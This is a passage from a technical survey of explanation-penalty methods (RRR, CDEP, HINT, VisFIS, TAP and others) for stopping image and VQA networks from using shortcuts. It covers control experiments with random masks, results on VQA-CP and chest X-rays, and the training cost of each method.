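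On the digits, the arbitrary and empty masks should give the same result if the program represents black as zero. The block normally contains only black pixels, so it would contribute nothing to the first layer, and its contextual-decomposition score would be zero in every later layer. Because the results differ, either the program rescales the pixels so that black is no longer zero, or it treats empty masks as a special case.

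In the second case, the softmax in the CDEP loss could be responsible. If it compares the marked part β with the remainder γ, a block with β = 0 has a penalty of

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{\gamma}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma}}$$

for each class. This is not zero, and it falls as γ rises. Training would then push up the scores of all classes for reasons unrelated to the mask, and with a weight of 1,000,000 it would push hard. Whether this would also turn the network away from the decoy is unclear.

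### Partial annotation is not a control

Several groups show that a penalty works even if only some images have masks. For example, Ghitu and colleagues report that their method R4 mitigates shortcuts when 20% of the training images are annotated. R4 is a variant of RRR that keeps the scores of the marked pixels small throughout a neighbourhood of each training image, not just at the image itself.

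Such results help estimate how much annotation is needed, but they do not show that the content of the masks matters. A penalty that restrained training in general, wherever the masks were placed, would also have a stronger effect when applied to more images. Such a penalty could also work with masks that cover only half of a decoy, so CDEP's good scores with those masks are weak evidence that it uses the annotation.

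### Random cues in visual question answering

The most thorough control of this kind comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a network receives a picture and a written question about it. The original version of HINT was designed for this task. The shortcut is to guess the answer from the question without using the picture, which often works because some answers are so common. The dataset VQA-CP exposes this shortcut by giving each type of question different answer frequencies in the training and test sets. For instance, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set.

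Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan examined HINT and a related method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). SCR divides the regions of a picture into important and unimportant ones, and penalises the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. It also penalises the network if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

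The experiments started with a trained network called UpDn, which represents a picture as a list of detected regions, and continued training it on the questions that have human cues. The HINT method used maps of where people looked, available for 9% of the questions, and the SCR method used cues derived from written explanations. The experiments then repeated the training with two kinds of meaningless cues. Irrelevant cues were one minus the human score, so the least important regions ranked highest. Random cues were numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

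Finally, they tried a regulariser that uses no cues. Alongside the ordinary loss, it trains the network to give every possible answer, including the correct one, a score of zero. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is an ordinary version of the dataset in which answer frequencies do not change between training and testing.

| Training | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test set | VQAv2, validation set |
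|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Regulariser without cues, on 1% of the questions | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

HINT gains 8.1 points on the test set with human cues and 8.0 with random ones, so at most about 1% of its gain depends on what people marked. Drawing new random cues every epoch made no difference. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant, but every version differed clearly from UpDn alone.

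Human cues seem to have changed which questions the HINT network answered correctly, but not how many it got right on VQA-CP. Pairs of HINT networks trained with irrelevant or random cues were both right or both wrong on 94% to 97% of the test questions. When one of the pair was trained with human cues instead, the figure was only 90% to 92%. On VQAv2, HINT lost less accuracy with human cues (3.1 points) than with random ones (4.9).

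HINT and SCR also did little to direct the network to the right regions. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region the answer was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant ones. Even with human cues, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's met this standard. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human scores rose from 0.01 to only 0.10. So these two losses did not work as intended, and the experiment cannot show what would happen if a loss did make the network use the regions people marked.

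### Why reversed answer frequencies reward any regulariser

Suppose 80% of the yes/no questions in training have the answer "no", but only 20% in the test set do. A network that always answers "no" scores 80% in training and 20% in the test. A regulariser that weakens this bias until the network answers at random brings both scores to 50%. Test accuracy rises by 30 points, although the network uses no more information from the images than before. If the network comes to favour "yes", its test accuracy can rise even further.

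This matches where the gains on VQA-CP came from. On yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and human cues, and to 66.9% with random cues. On questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no, accuracy hardly changed, going from 47.2% to 47.5% with human cues and to 46.9% with random ones. Training accuracy fell in every case, as expected if the networks had stopped using a shortcut that worked on the training set.

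The regulariser without cues is well suited to countering such tendencies. With a target of zero, an answer with probability p adds −log(1 − p) to the loss, and the derivative with respect to the answer's logit is p. If the network gives "no" a probability of 0.8 and "yes" 0.2, the regulariser pushes the logit for "no" down four times as hard as the logit for "yes".

This explanation does not carry over to the decoy datasets, where the shades are random at test time and forgetting alone does not improve accuracy. The annotations also mark different things. In VQA, the shortcut is in the wording of the question, so no mark on the picture can cover it and HINT and SCR can counter it only indirectly, whereas the DecoyMNIST mask covers the shortcut itself. The failure of human cues in VQA is therefore weak evidence against RRR, which passes its own control.

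Nor does a general regulariser reliably remove shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed a linear model whose inputs include both useful features and shortcuts. They considered L2 regularisation, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Along each independent direction in the data, L2 multiplies the fitted weight by

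$$\frac{v}{v + \lambda}$$

where v is the variance of the data in that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with a variance of 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with a variance of 0.25 keeps only 20%. A prominent shortcut can therefore survive better than a subtle feature of the real object. Hong and colleagues stress that L2 suppresses useful features along with shortcuts.

They also state that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut, but the formula does not imply this, because a direction usually mixes several features. Suppose the target equals a useful feature u with variance 1, and the shortcut is u plus independent noise of variance 1. Without regularisation, the weights are 1 for the feature and 0 for the shortcut. With λ = 1, they become 0.4 and 0.2, so L2 makes the model use a shortcut that it did not use before.

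### Replies from the VQA literature

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, took up the challenge with a method that does depend on human cues. VisFIS combines four additional losses:

- The network should give the correct answer when it receives only the relevant objects.
- It should be uncertain when it receives only the irrelevant ones.
- Its input gradients should be small for irrelevant objects, as in RRR.
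- Its input gradients should match the human importance scores.

They tested it on three VQA datasets with changed answer frequencies. They also included an annotation-free baseline that trains the network to answer correctly while random objects are hidden. The table gives UpDn's accuracy in percent on the test sets with changed frequencies.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
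| UpDn alone | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden, no annotations | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS, human cues | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS beats the other methods with human cues but falls below UpDn alone with random ones, so the content of its cues matters. It also improves slightly on ordinary test sets, so it does not work by sacrificing what the network learned in training.

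However, the comparison with random cues exaggerates how much relevant annotations help. Random cues are harmful in VisFIS because they train the network to be uncertain when it has the objects it needs. A better baseline is the best training that uses no annotations. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, the gain over that baseline is 4.7 points, compared with 10.5 over random cues.

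Little of this gain seems to come from penalising the gradients of irrelevant objects, the part that resembles RRR. On CLEVR-XAI, that penalty on its own gave 38.9%, no better than hiding random objects. Matching the gradients to the human scores gave 41.6%, and training on the relevant objects alone gave 40.9%.

In a later reply, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) question whether the human cues in earlier experiments were correct. They point out that VQA networks usually receive a list of objects from a detector, which often misses or misidentifies the relevant ones. Only about 30% of the training questions in their GQA experiments came with all the information needed to answer them. Earlier studies also matched cues to objects by position alone, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant. When Reich and Schultz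 also checked what the objects were, only 2.6 remained, so more than half of the "human" cues were irrelevant.

They corrected the training data by adding the missing objects and checking the content of each cue. They also tested the networks separately on questions where the detector had supplied everything needed. The table shows how many points each method gained over UpDn trained on the same data, on test questions whose answer frequencies differ from those in training. AttAlign simply aligns the network's attention weights with the human scores.

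| Method | Usual training, all questions | Corrected training, all questions | Corrected training, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| AttAlign | −0.9 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +3.3 | +6.3 |

All four methods do better with accurate cues. On ordinary test questions, only AttAlign loses accuracy after the corrected training, by 0.4 points. But HINT and SCR still gain less than 2 points. The comparison between cues matched by position and cues checked for content is the closest thing to a control with poor annotations. On the answerable questions, checking the content raises accuracy by 2.4 points with VisFIS and 0.7 with HINT. This suggests content matters a good deal for VisFIS and only slightly, if at all, for HINT.

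The correction did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, whose questions rely more on common sense and whose pictures have sparser annotations. Reich and Schultz consider that dataset poorly suited to their analysis. Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that networks can use shortcuts to pass even the tests with changed frequencies. If so, accuracy on those tests does not reliably show whether a network uses the right part of the picture.

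### Masks on X-rays with and without a shortcut

Another control keeps the correct masks but removes the shortcut. If a penalty still improves accuracy, some of its benefit does not come from countering shortcuts. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues ran this control with a ResNet-18 on two sets of chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019).

One task was to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two sources. In the training set, 90% of the healthy patients came from one source and 90% of the sick ones from the other. In the test set this was reversed. Every image had the same circular mask, which excluded the edges, where the sources differ visibly. The other task was to recognise pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the masks were boxes drawn around the affected areas. For both tasks, the researchers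 also built a version of the data without the shortcut.

The experiment compared RRR with two other penalties, GradMask and ActDiff. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it outside the relevant region. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's activations for the full image and for a copy in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled. The experiment also included a network trained only on the shuffled copies, which uses the masks without any penalty. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how far the most important pixels, according to input gradients, overlapped with the boxes (1 is a perfect match).

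| Training | Heart, shortcut reversed | Heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut reversed | Pneumonia, no shortcut | Overlap, pneumonia, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

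Without the shortcut, none of the methods helped noticeably and some did serious damage. The penalties therefore do not improve these networks in general.

The pneumonia results also show that a reversed shortcut can make a method look better than it is, as in VQA-CP. Training on shuffled copies raised the network's AUC from 0.20 to 0.56, but the network scored 0.50 on data without the shortcut, so it had learned practically nothing about pneumonia that it could apply to whole images. GradMask's AUC of 0.49 is also no better than guessing. Only ActDiff did clearly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.68.

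Viviano and colleagues mainly asked whether better explanations go with better generalisation, and found no reliable link in the X-rays. ActDiff had the highest AUC under the reversed pneumonia shortcut, although its overlap with the boxes was slightly lower than without a penalty. GradMask had the best overlap, but its accuracy was too low to be useful. Ying and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their data, agreement with the human cues predicted a correct answer only when the explanation also reflected how the network behaved when they removed or kept the highlighted objects.

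The RRR penalty may have been too weak on pneumonia in the X-ray study. The search for its weight stopped at 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, and the RRR network is almost indistinguishable from the unpenalised one. On the heart images, however, the penalty was strong enough to do harm, or at least to make training unstable.

More recent work also shows that the penalties are not general improvements. In the clothing experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues, neither the penalties nor the methods that alter the training images brought a noteworthy gain when the data contained no shortcut. This was true even though they chose each penalty weight by its test accuracy, which favours the penalties. When the data contained shortcuts, the penalties raised the share of the explanation lying on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training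 on the object alone, with the background removed, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

However, testing a penalty on a shortcut-free dataset cannot replace testing it with an arbitrary mask. A penalty could disrupt shortcut learning wherever the mask lies, yet not help a network that has no shortcut to learn. This may be true of CDEP on DecoyMNIST.

### Designing a sound control

The control mask should cover the same area as the correct one, because most of these losses sum scores over the marked pixels, so a larger mask means a larger penalty. It should also lie where the shortcut never appears. The block that Friedrich and colleagues used on the digits meets both conditions, except that it has 15 pixels instead of 16.

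Shuffling the correct masks between images is an easy but poor alternative. The decoy in DecoyMNIST has four possible positions, so a shuffled mask covers the right corner in a quarter of the images, or about 15,000 of the 60,000 in the training set. RRR needs only a few dozen correct masks, so it would probably do almost as well with shuffled masks as with correct ones, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the annotations were useless.

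Even the masks on the wrong corners would carry some information. A small gradient at an empty corner means that the output would hardly change if a faint grey square appeared there. Since the same network processes every image, this insensitivity can carry over to images that do have a square in that corner. Choosing a corner that is empty in the current image is therefore not enough to make the mask uninformative.

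For a natural shortcut, the control must also mark the same images as the real annotations. In the skin-lesion data, only benign images have patches, so the penalty applies only to them. This could affect how readily the network predicts cancer, even if the position of the mask makes no difference. A suitable control would move each mask to an equally large area of plain skin in the same image. Patches can appear in many places, so some of these areas would overlap with the positions of patches in other images, and the control would probably produce a small gain. Friedrich and colleagues ran their control only on the decoy datasets, and Rieger and colleagues did not report one for CDEP's small lead on the skin-lesion data.

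Lambda needs tuning again for the control, over the same range and by the same rule as for the correct masks. Friedrich and colleagues chose one value per method and dataset using correct masks and kept it for all their experiments, which gives the correct masks an advantage. With a different lambda, RRR might gain more than 3.3 points from the arbitrary block, and RBR might not collapse. CDEP would still fail the control, because choosing the best lambda for the arbitrary block could only raise its result further.

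The test set should pair the shortcut with classes at random instead of reversing the pairing, so that a network cannot raise its accuracy just by forgetting what it learned. It also helps to compare the penalty with an equally well-tuned regulariser that needs no annotations, such as weight decay. If the penalty does not outperform that regulariser, it does not justify the work of drawing masks.

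Five runs are too few if the control is unstable. With the arbitrary block, RRR's accuracy on the digits had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the average of five runs has a standard error of more than 2 points. Reducing this to 1 point would take 25 to 30 runs, which is practical for a small network on DecoyMNIST but compute-intensive for a VGG-16 on skin lesions.

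## Training time and memory

The penalties slow each training step by very different amounts. On a VGG-16, RRR makes training almost five times slower, while TAP hardly slows it.

### Differentiating a gradient

In an ordinary training step, the program runs the image through the network to compute the prediction loss, keeping every layer's activations in memory. It then works backwards from the loss to calculate how each weight affects it.

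Before computing the weight gradients, RRR adds a backward pass from the summed log-probabilities to the pixels, which gives the input gradient used to compute the penalty. The penalty depends on the weights through both the forward pass and this backward pass, so the program has to store the intermediate results of both and differentiate through them. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) derives general rules for this procedure.

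It may seem that this could not work with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Consider a network with one layer of hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j \, \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_d w_{jd}\, x_d\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d} = \sum_j v_j\, h_j\, w_{jd}$$

Here h_j is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. Differentiating the input gradient with respect to a pixel again gives zero, because a small change in the pixel normally leaves every h_j as it was. But the update needs the derivatives with respect to the weights, and these are not zero:

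$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_{jd}\, \partial x_d} = v_j\, h_j, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial v_j\, \partial x_d} = h_j\, w_{jd}$$

Suppose a network has one input pixel of brightness 1 and one hidden unit, with weights w = 0.5 and v = 2. The input gradient is vw = 1, and the penalty is its square, which is also 1. The penalty's derivative is 2v²w = 4 with respect to w and 2vw² = 1 with respect to v. One step of gradient descent on the penalty with a learning rate of 0.1 changes w to 0.1 and v to 1.9, which reduces the input gradient to 0.19. Rieger and colleagues state that gradient penalties require every component of the network to be twice differentiable, but in practice ReLU is smooth enough.

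The derivative does not indicate when the input gradient is about to jump, which happens if a weight changes enough to switch a unit off. Etmann describes these jumps in the loss of ReLU networks but argues that they cause little trouble when training uses batches of images.

### Counting the passes

Most of the computation in a CNN is multiplying weights by activations. An ordinary backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because each layer needs one set of products for the gradient of its weights and another for the gradient it passes to the previous layer. An unpenalised training step therefore takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

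With RRR, the forward pass costs 1 unit and the trip back to the pixels another 1, since it does not need the weight derivatives yet. Differentiating through both costs 4, for a total of 6 units, or twice the cost of an unpenalised step. A program that calculates the prediction loss in a separate pass needs 9. The same kind of count gives rough estimates for the other methods:

| Method | Extra work in each step | Estimated cost (unpenalised = 1) |
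|---|---|---|
| RRR | Backward pass to the pixels, then differentiating it | 2–3 |
| Expected gradients | The same for a blended image, which needs its own forward pass | 3 |
| RBR | A second derivative, then differentiating that | 7–8 |
| CDEP | Two more sets of activations, β and γ | 2–3 |
| RRR-G and HINT | Backward pass to the last convolutional layer, then differentiating it | 1–2 |
| TAP | Adding up activations that already exist | 1 |
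| CE | A second copy of each image | 2 |

RBR takes so much computation because its formula already contains a second derivative, which training has to differentiate again. RRR would also take far more computation if it penalised each class's gradient separately, because the work grows in proportion to the number of classes, as Etmann notes. RRR avoids this by summing the log-probabilities before taking the gradient. For penalties that need every class's gradient, Etmann gives a method that saves up to a third of the calculations when the network uses activation functions such as ReLU.

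Grad-CAM penalties also differentiate a gradient, but that gradient only has to reach the last convolutional layer. The fully connected layers after that layer account for about 10% of the multiplications in the small CNN that Rieger and colleagues used, and less than 1% in VGG-16. The convolutional layers account for the rest and need only an ordinary backward pass. The estimate rises to 2 if the program runs a separate forward pass for the explanation.

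### Measured times

The next table puts the published timings side by side as multiples of unpenalised training. The first row gives the unpenalised speed itself.

| Method | DecoyMNIST, Rieger and colleagues | DecoyMNIST, Friedrich and colleagues | VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues | DenseNet-121, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 4.7 s per epoch | 96 s for 50 epochs | 12.1 steps/s | 38.5 steps/s | 11.6 steps/s |
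| RRR | 2.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Expected gradients | 3.8 | – | – | – | – |
| RBR | – | 10.5 | 7.1 | 5.3 | out of memory |
| CDEP | 3.6 | 4.7 | – | – | – |
| RRR-G | – | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| HINT | – | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| TAP | – | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CE | – | 1.9 | – | – | – |

RBR is the slowest method in every comparison that includes it, and TAP adds almost no training time, as estimated. On the chest X-rays, 50 epochs with a VGG-16 take about 14,700 steps. At the speeds measured in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, these steps take 20 minutes without a penalty, 21 with TAP, 94 with RRR and 144 with RBR.

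The DecoyMNIST timings are a poor guide to larger networks. With batches of 64, a step of unpenalised training took Rieger and colleagues about 5 milliseconds, but its multiplications should take a graphics card well under 1 millisecond. Overheads such as loading data and starting each operation must take up most of the time. A penalty with many small operations will therefore look slow on this network even if it involves few multiplications. This probably inflates the timing for CDEP, which needs several extra operations to divide up the bias in every layer, and it may also explain why RRR-G and HINT take three times as long as unpenalised training.

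Small differences between Friedrich and colleagues' timings mean little. RBR and HINT each took 19% longer on DecoyFMNIST than on DecoyMNIST, although the two datasets have the same number of images, of the same size. CDEP took 8% less time than RRR on DecoyMNIST (451 versus 492 seconds), which is too small a difference to rank them.

### Measured memory

Only two of the groups published memory figures. The first row shows gigabytes and the others show multiples of it.

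| Method | Small CNN, Rieger and colleagues | VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues | DenseNet-121, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.027 GB | 4.4 GB | 2.5 GB | 4.4 GB |
| RRR | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Expected gradients | 1.7 | – | – | – |
| RBR | – | 2.0 | 1.6 | out of memory |
| CDEP | 2.5 | – | – | – |
| TAP | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

According to Rieger and colleagues, even the simplest gradient methods more than double the memory needed for training. This is true of RRR on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, but not on ResNet-18 or on their own small network. Zhang and colleagues claim that TAP takes about a quarter of the training time of RRR and RBR and half the memory. Their claim about time is about right for RRR and may understate the saving over RBR, but on ResNet-18 TAP needs 78% as much memory as RRR.

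On a VGG-16, RRR used 9.7 GB for a batch of 16 images, nearly all of the card's 10 GB. This would explain why Rieger and colleagues could not use larger batches for RRR on the skin lesions. With DenseNet-121, RBR did not fit in memory at 16 images per batch, so Zhang and colleagues used batches of 8.

### Is CDEP orders of magnitude faster?

In Rieger and colleagues' measurements, CDEP took 53% longer than RRR, was only 4% faster than expected gradients, and used 48% more memory than either. They nonetheless describe CDEP as "often orders of magnitude faster and more memory efficient" than recent gradient-based methods, and Singh and colleagues repeat the claim. In the study by Friedrich and colleagues, CDEP was slightly faster than RRR but needed the most GPU capacity of all the methods.

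CDEP's formulas require the program to store β and γ for every activation it will later differentiate through, so the extra memory should grow with batch size and network size. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Rieger and colleagues that CDEP adds only a small constant amount of memory to ordinary training.

Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that CDEP is similar to the other methods on DecoyMNIST, but say it has an advantage when the early layers are frozen, meaning their weights don't change during training. In their skin-lesion networks, the frozen convolutional layers produce the same activations for an image in every epoch. If the mask is fixed, β and γ at the top of these layers stay the same too. The program can calculate and store them once, then train only the small part of the network above these layers. For VGG-16, β and γ together contain 50,176 numbers per image, which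 take up about 4 GB for all 21,654 skin-lesion images.

RRR cannot take this shortcut. Its gradient has to reach the pixels, and the signal that enters the frozen layers from above changes whenever the fully connected weights change. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the frozen layers' output a with respect to the pixels, then

$$\nabla_x f = J^{T}\, \nabla_a f$$

J stays constant, so the program could in principle store it. But for a 224×224 colour image, J has 25,088 rows and 150,528 columns and would take 15 GB per image. The program therefore has to go through all the convolutional layers again in every step.

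Under these conditions the claim is plausible. With stored activations, a CDEP step takes about 0.07 units, because the fully connected layers account for only 0.8% of a forward pass. An RRR step still takes about 3 units, about forty times as much. Reading the stored activations from disk would reduce the advantage, and random cropping or flipping of the training images would remove most of it, since each altered image has different activations. Rieger and colleagues published timings only for the small network trained in full, so nobody can check the size of the saving from their results.

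RRR-G shares this advantage with contextual decomposition. When the convolutional layers are frozen, it can also work from stored activations, because Grad-CAM needs gradients only down to the last convolutional layer. The hidden-layer penalty of Dreyer and colleagues could do the same if it targeted that layer. TAP would have no effect with these layers frozen, because training could not change the activations it penalises.

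### Tuning, crashed runs and clipping

Finding a good lambda can take far longer than the final training run. Friedrich and colleagues used five random seeds for each value. If they varied lambda in tenfold steps, they tried nine values, or 45 runs per method. At their measured speeds, the search on DecoyMNIST would take 3.6 hours for RRR-G, 5.6 for CDEP, 6.2 for RRR and 12.6 for RBR, compared with a minute and a half for a single unpenalised run.

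The differences in training time become a practical obstacle on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues tried ten values of lambda per method on the X-rays. With one run per value, a search of that size on a VGG-16 would take about 3.5 hours for TAP, 16 for RRR and 24 for RBR. Researchers with limited computing time can therefore tune a fast penalty more thoroughly, which may make it look better in a comparison. A slow method needs fewer attempts if it works over a wide range of lambda, as RRR does on the decoy squares, and this can offset some of the disadvantage.

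Automatic weighting might replace part of the search. *When Losses Align* (2026) tests a method that uses the gradients of the losses to set their weights within a single run. It lengthened an epoch by 34% on average, whereas conventional searches typically need dozens of complete runs. The experiments used recurrent networks on sequences of events and had no explanation penalty. Applying the method to such a penalty would not be straightforward, because using the shortcut lowers the prediction loss on the training data but raises the penalty.

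Training with RBR, HINT and CDEP also collapses occasionally, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute mainly to a large difference in size between the penalty and the prediction loss. In the one-unit network above, an oversized penalty can do lasting damage. With a lambda of 10 instead of 1, the same step of gradient descent changes w from 0.5 to −3.5. The unit is then off for every positive brightness and its gradient is zero, so training on such images cannot switch it back on. Friedrich and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so their networks would not have jumped like this, but a very large penalty can still outweigh the prediction loss.

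Friedrich and colleagues' main remedy, mostly for RBR and RRR-G, was to clip the penalty at a fixed maximum. They do not specify how they clipped it, which affects how well this works. If the program replaces any larger value with the maximum, the penalty is constant above that point and stops changing the weights when the network relies most on the shortcut. Scaling the penalty down instead would still move the weights in the right direction. They also tested different lambdas without clipping, so the values they chose may not be the best for training with clipping.

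Rieger and colleagues used a fixed lambda but expect that setting it in proportion to the prediction loss could make training more stable. They suggest a lower learning rate as an alternative. A proportional lambda would keep the prediction loss and the penalty from diverging in size, but the penalty would also weaken as the network learned to predict the training labels, whether from the object or from the shortcut.

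### Larger networks and transformers

On large transformers, the main obstacle to gradient penalties has been software. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) needed a penalty on squared input gradients, much like RRR without a mask, to stabilise training. Training with this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which three standard tools did not support: FlashAttention, which computes attention quickly and with less memory; FSDP, which splits a network across several graphics cards; and gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating activations when they are needed. Smaller transformers can be trained without these tools, and Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 with input-gradient penalties.

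The video researchers instead compared the network's output for an image with its output for a slightly altered copy, and penalised the difference. The same idea works with a mask. Write F for the summed log-probabilities, and add random noise ε, with mean 0 and variance 1, to the masked pixels, scaled by a small number σ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{F(x + \sigma\, M \odot \varepsilon) - F(x)}{\sigma}\right)^2\right] \approx \sum_d \left(M_d\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

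The right-hand side is the RRR penalty for one image. The approximation holds because a small change in the pixels alters F by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient, and the products of different pixels' noise average out to zero. Each step needs two forward passes and ordinary backward passes through both, about twice the computation of unpenalised training. In theory, this is no less than RRR needs, but the program never differentiates a gradient. A single draw of noise gives only a rough estimate, so the errors have to average out over many steps. RRR detects nothing in the flat part of a saturated decoy, but a larger σ could change the pixels enough to get past it.

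Forward-mode differentiation is another option. The program chooses a direction in which to change the image and computes the effect of that change through the layers alongside the activations. If the direction is random and confined to the mask, the square of the result equals the RRR penalty on average, without the approximation error of a finite change. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) claims that accumulating derivatives this way has the same asymptotic complexity as an ordinary forward pass. This can hold only for a small, fixed number of directions, because computing every derivative requires one direction for each of the 150,528 input values of a 224×224 colour image.

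Software support for forward-mode differentiation is improving. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) needed a custom version of FlashAttention-2 because the standard one did not support it. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) combines forward-mode differentiation with FSDP and gradient checkpointing, using an attention routine already available in PyTorch. But exact second-order methods remain difficult on large models. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls them "memory-exploding" and incompatible with FlashAttention, and replaces them with an estimate that needs only one backward pass. None of these papers penalises explanations, so they show which calculations are feasible on large networks, not whether the penalties would remove shortcuts there.

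A simpler way to save time is to use fewer masks, because the program can skip the extra work for images without one. On a VGG-16, RRR's extra work takes about 3.7 times as long as an unpenalised step when all 16 images in a batch have masks. With two masked images, it should take about half as long as an unpenalised step, although graphics cards process small groups less efficiently. RRR needed only a few dozen masks on the decoy squares, so using fewer masks might reduce accuracy only slightly on shortcuts that are equally easy to remove.
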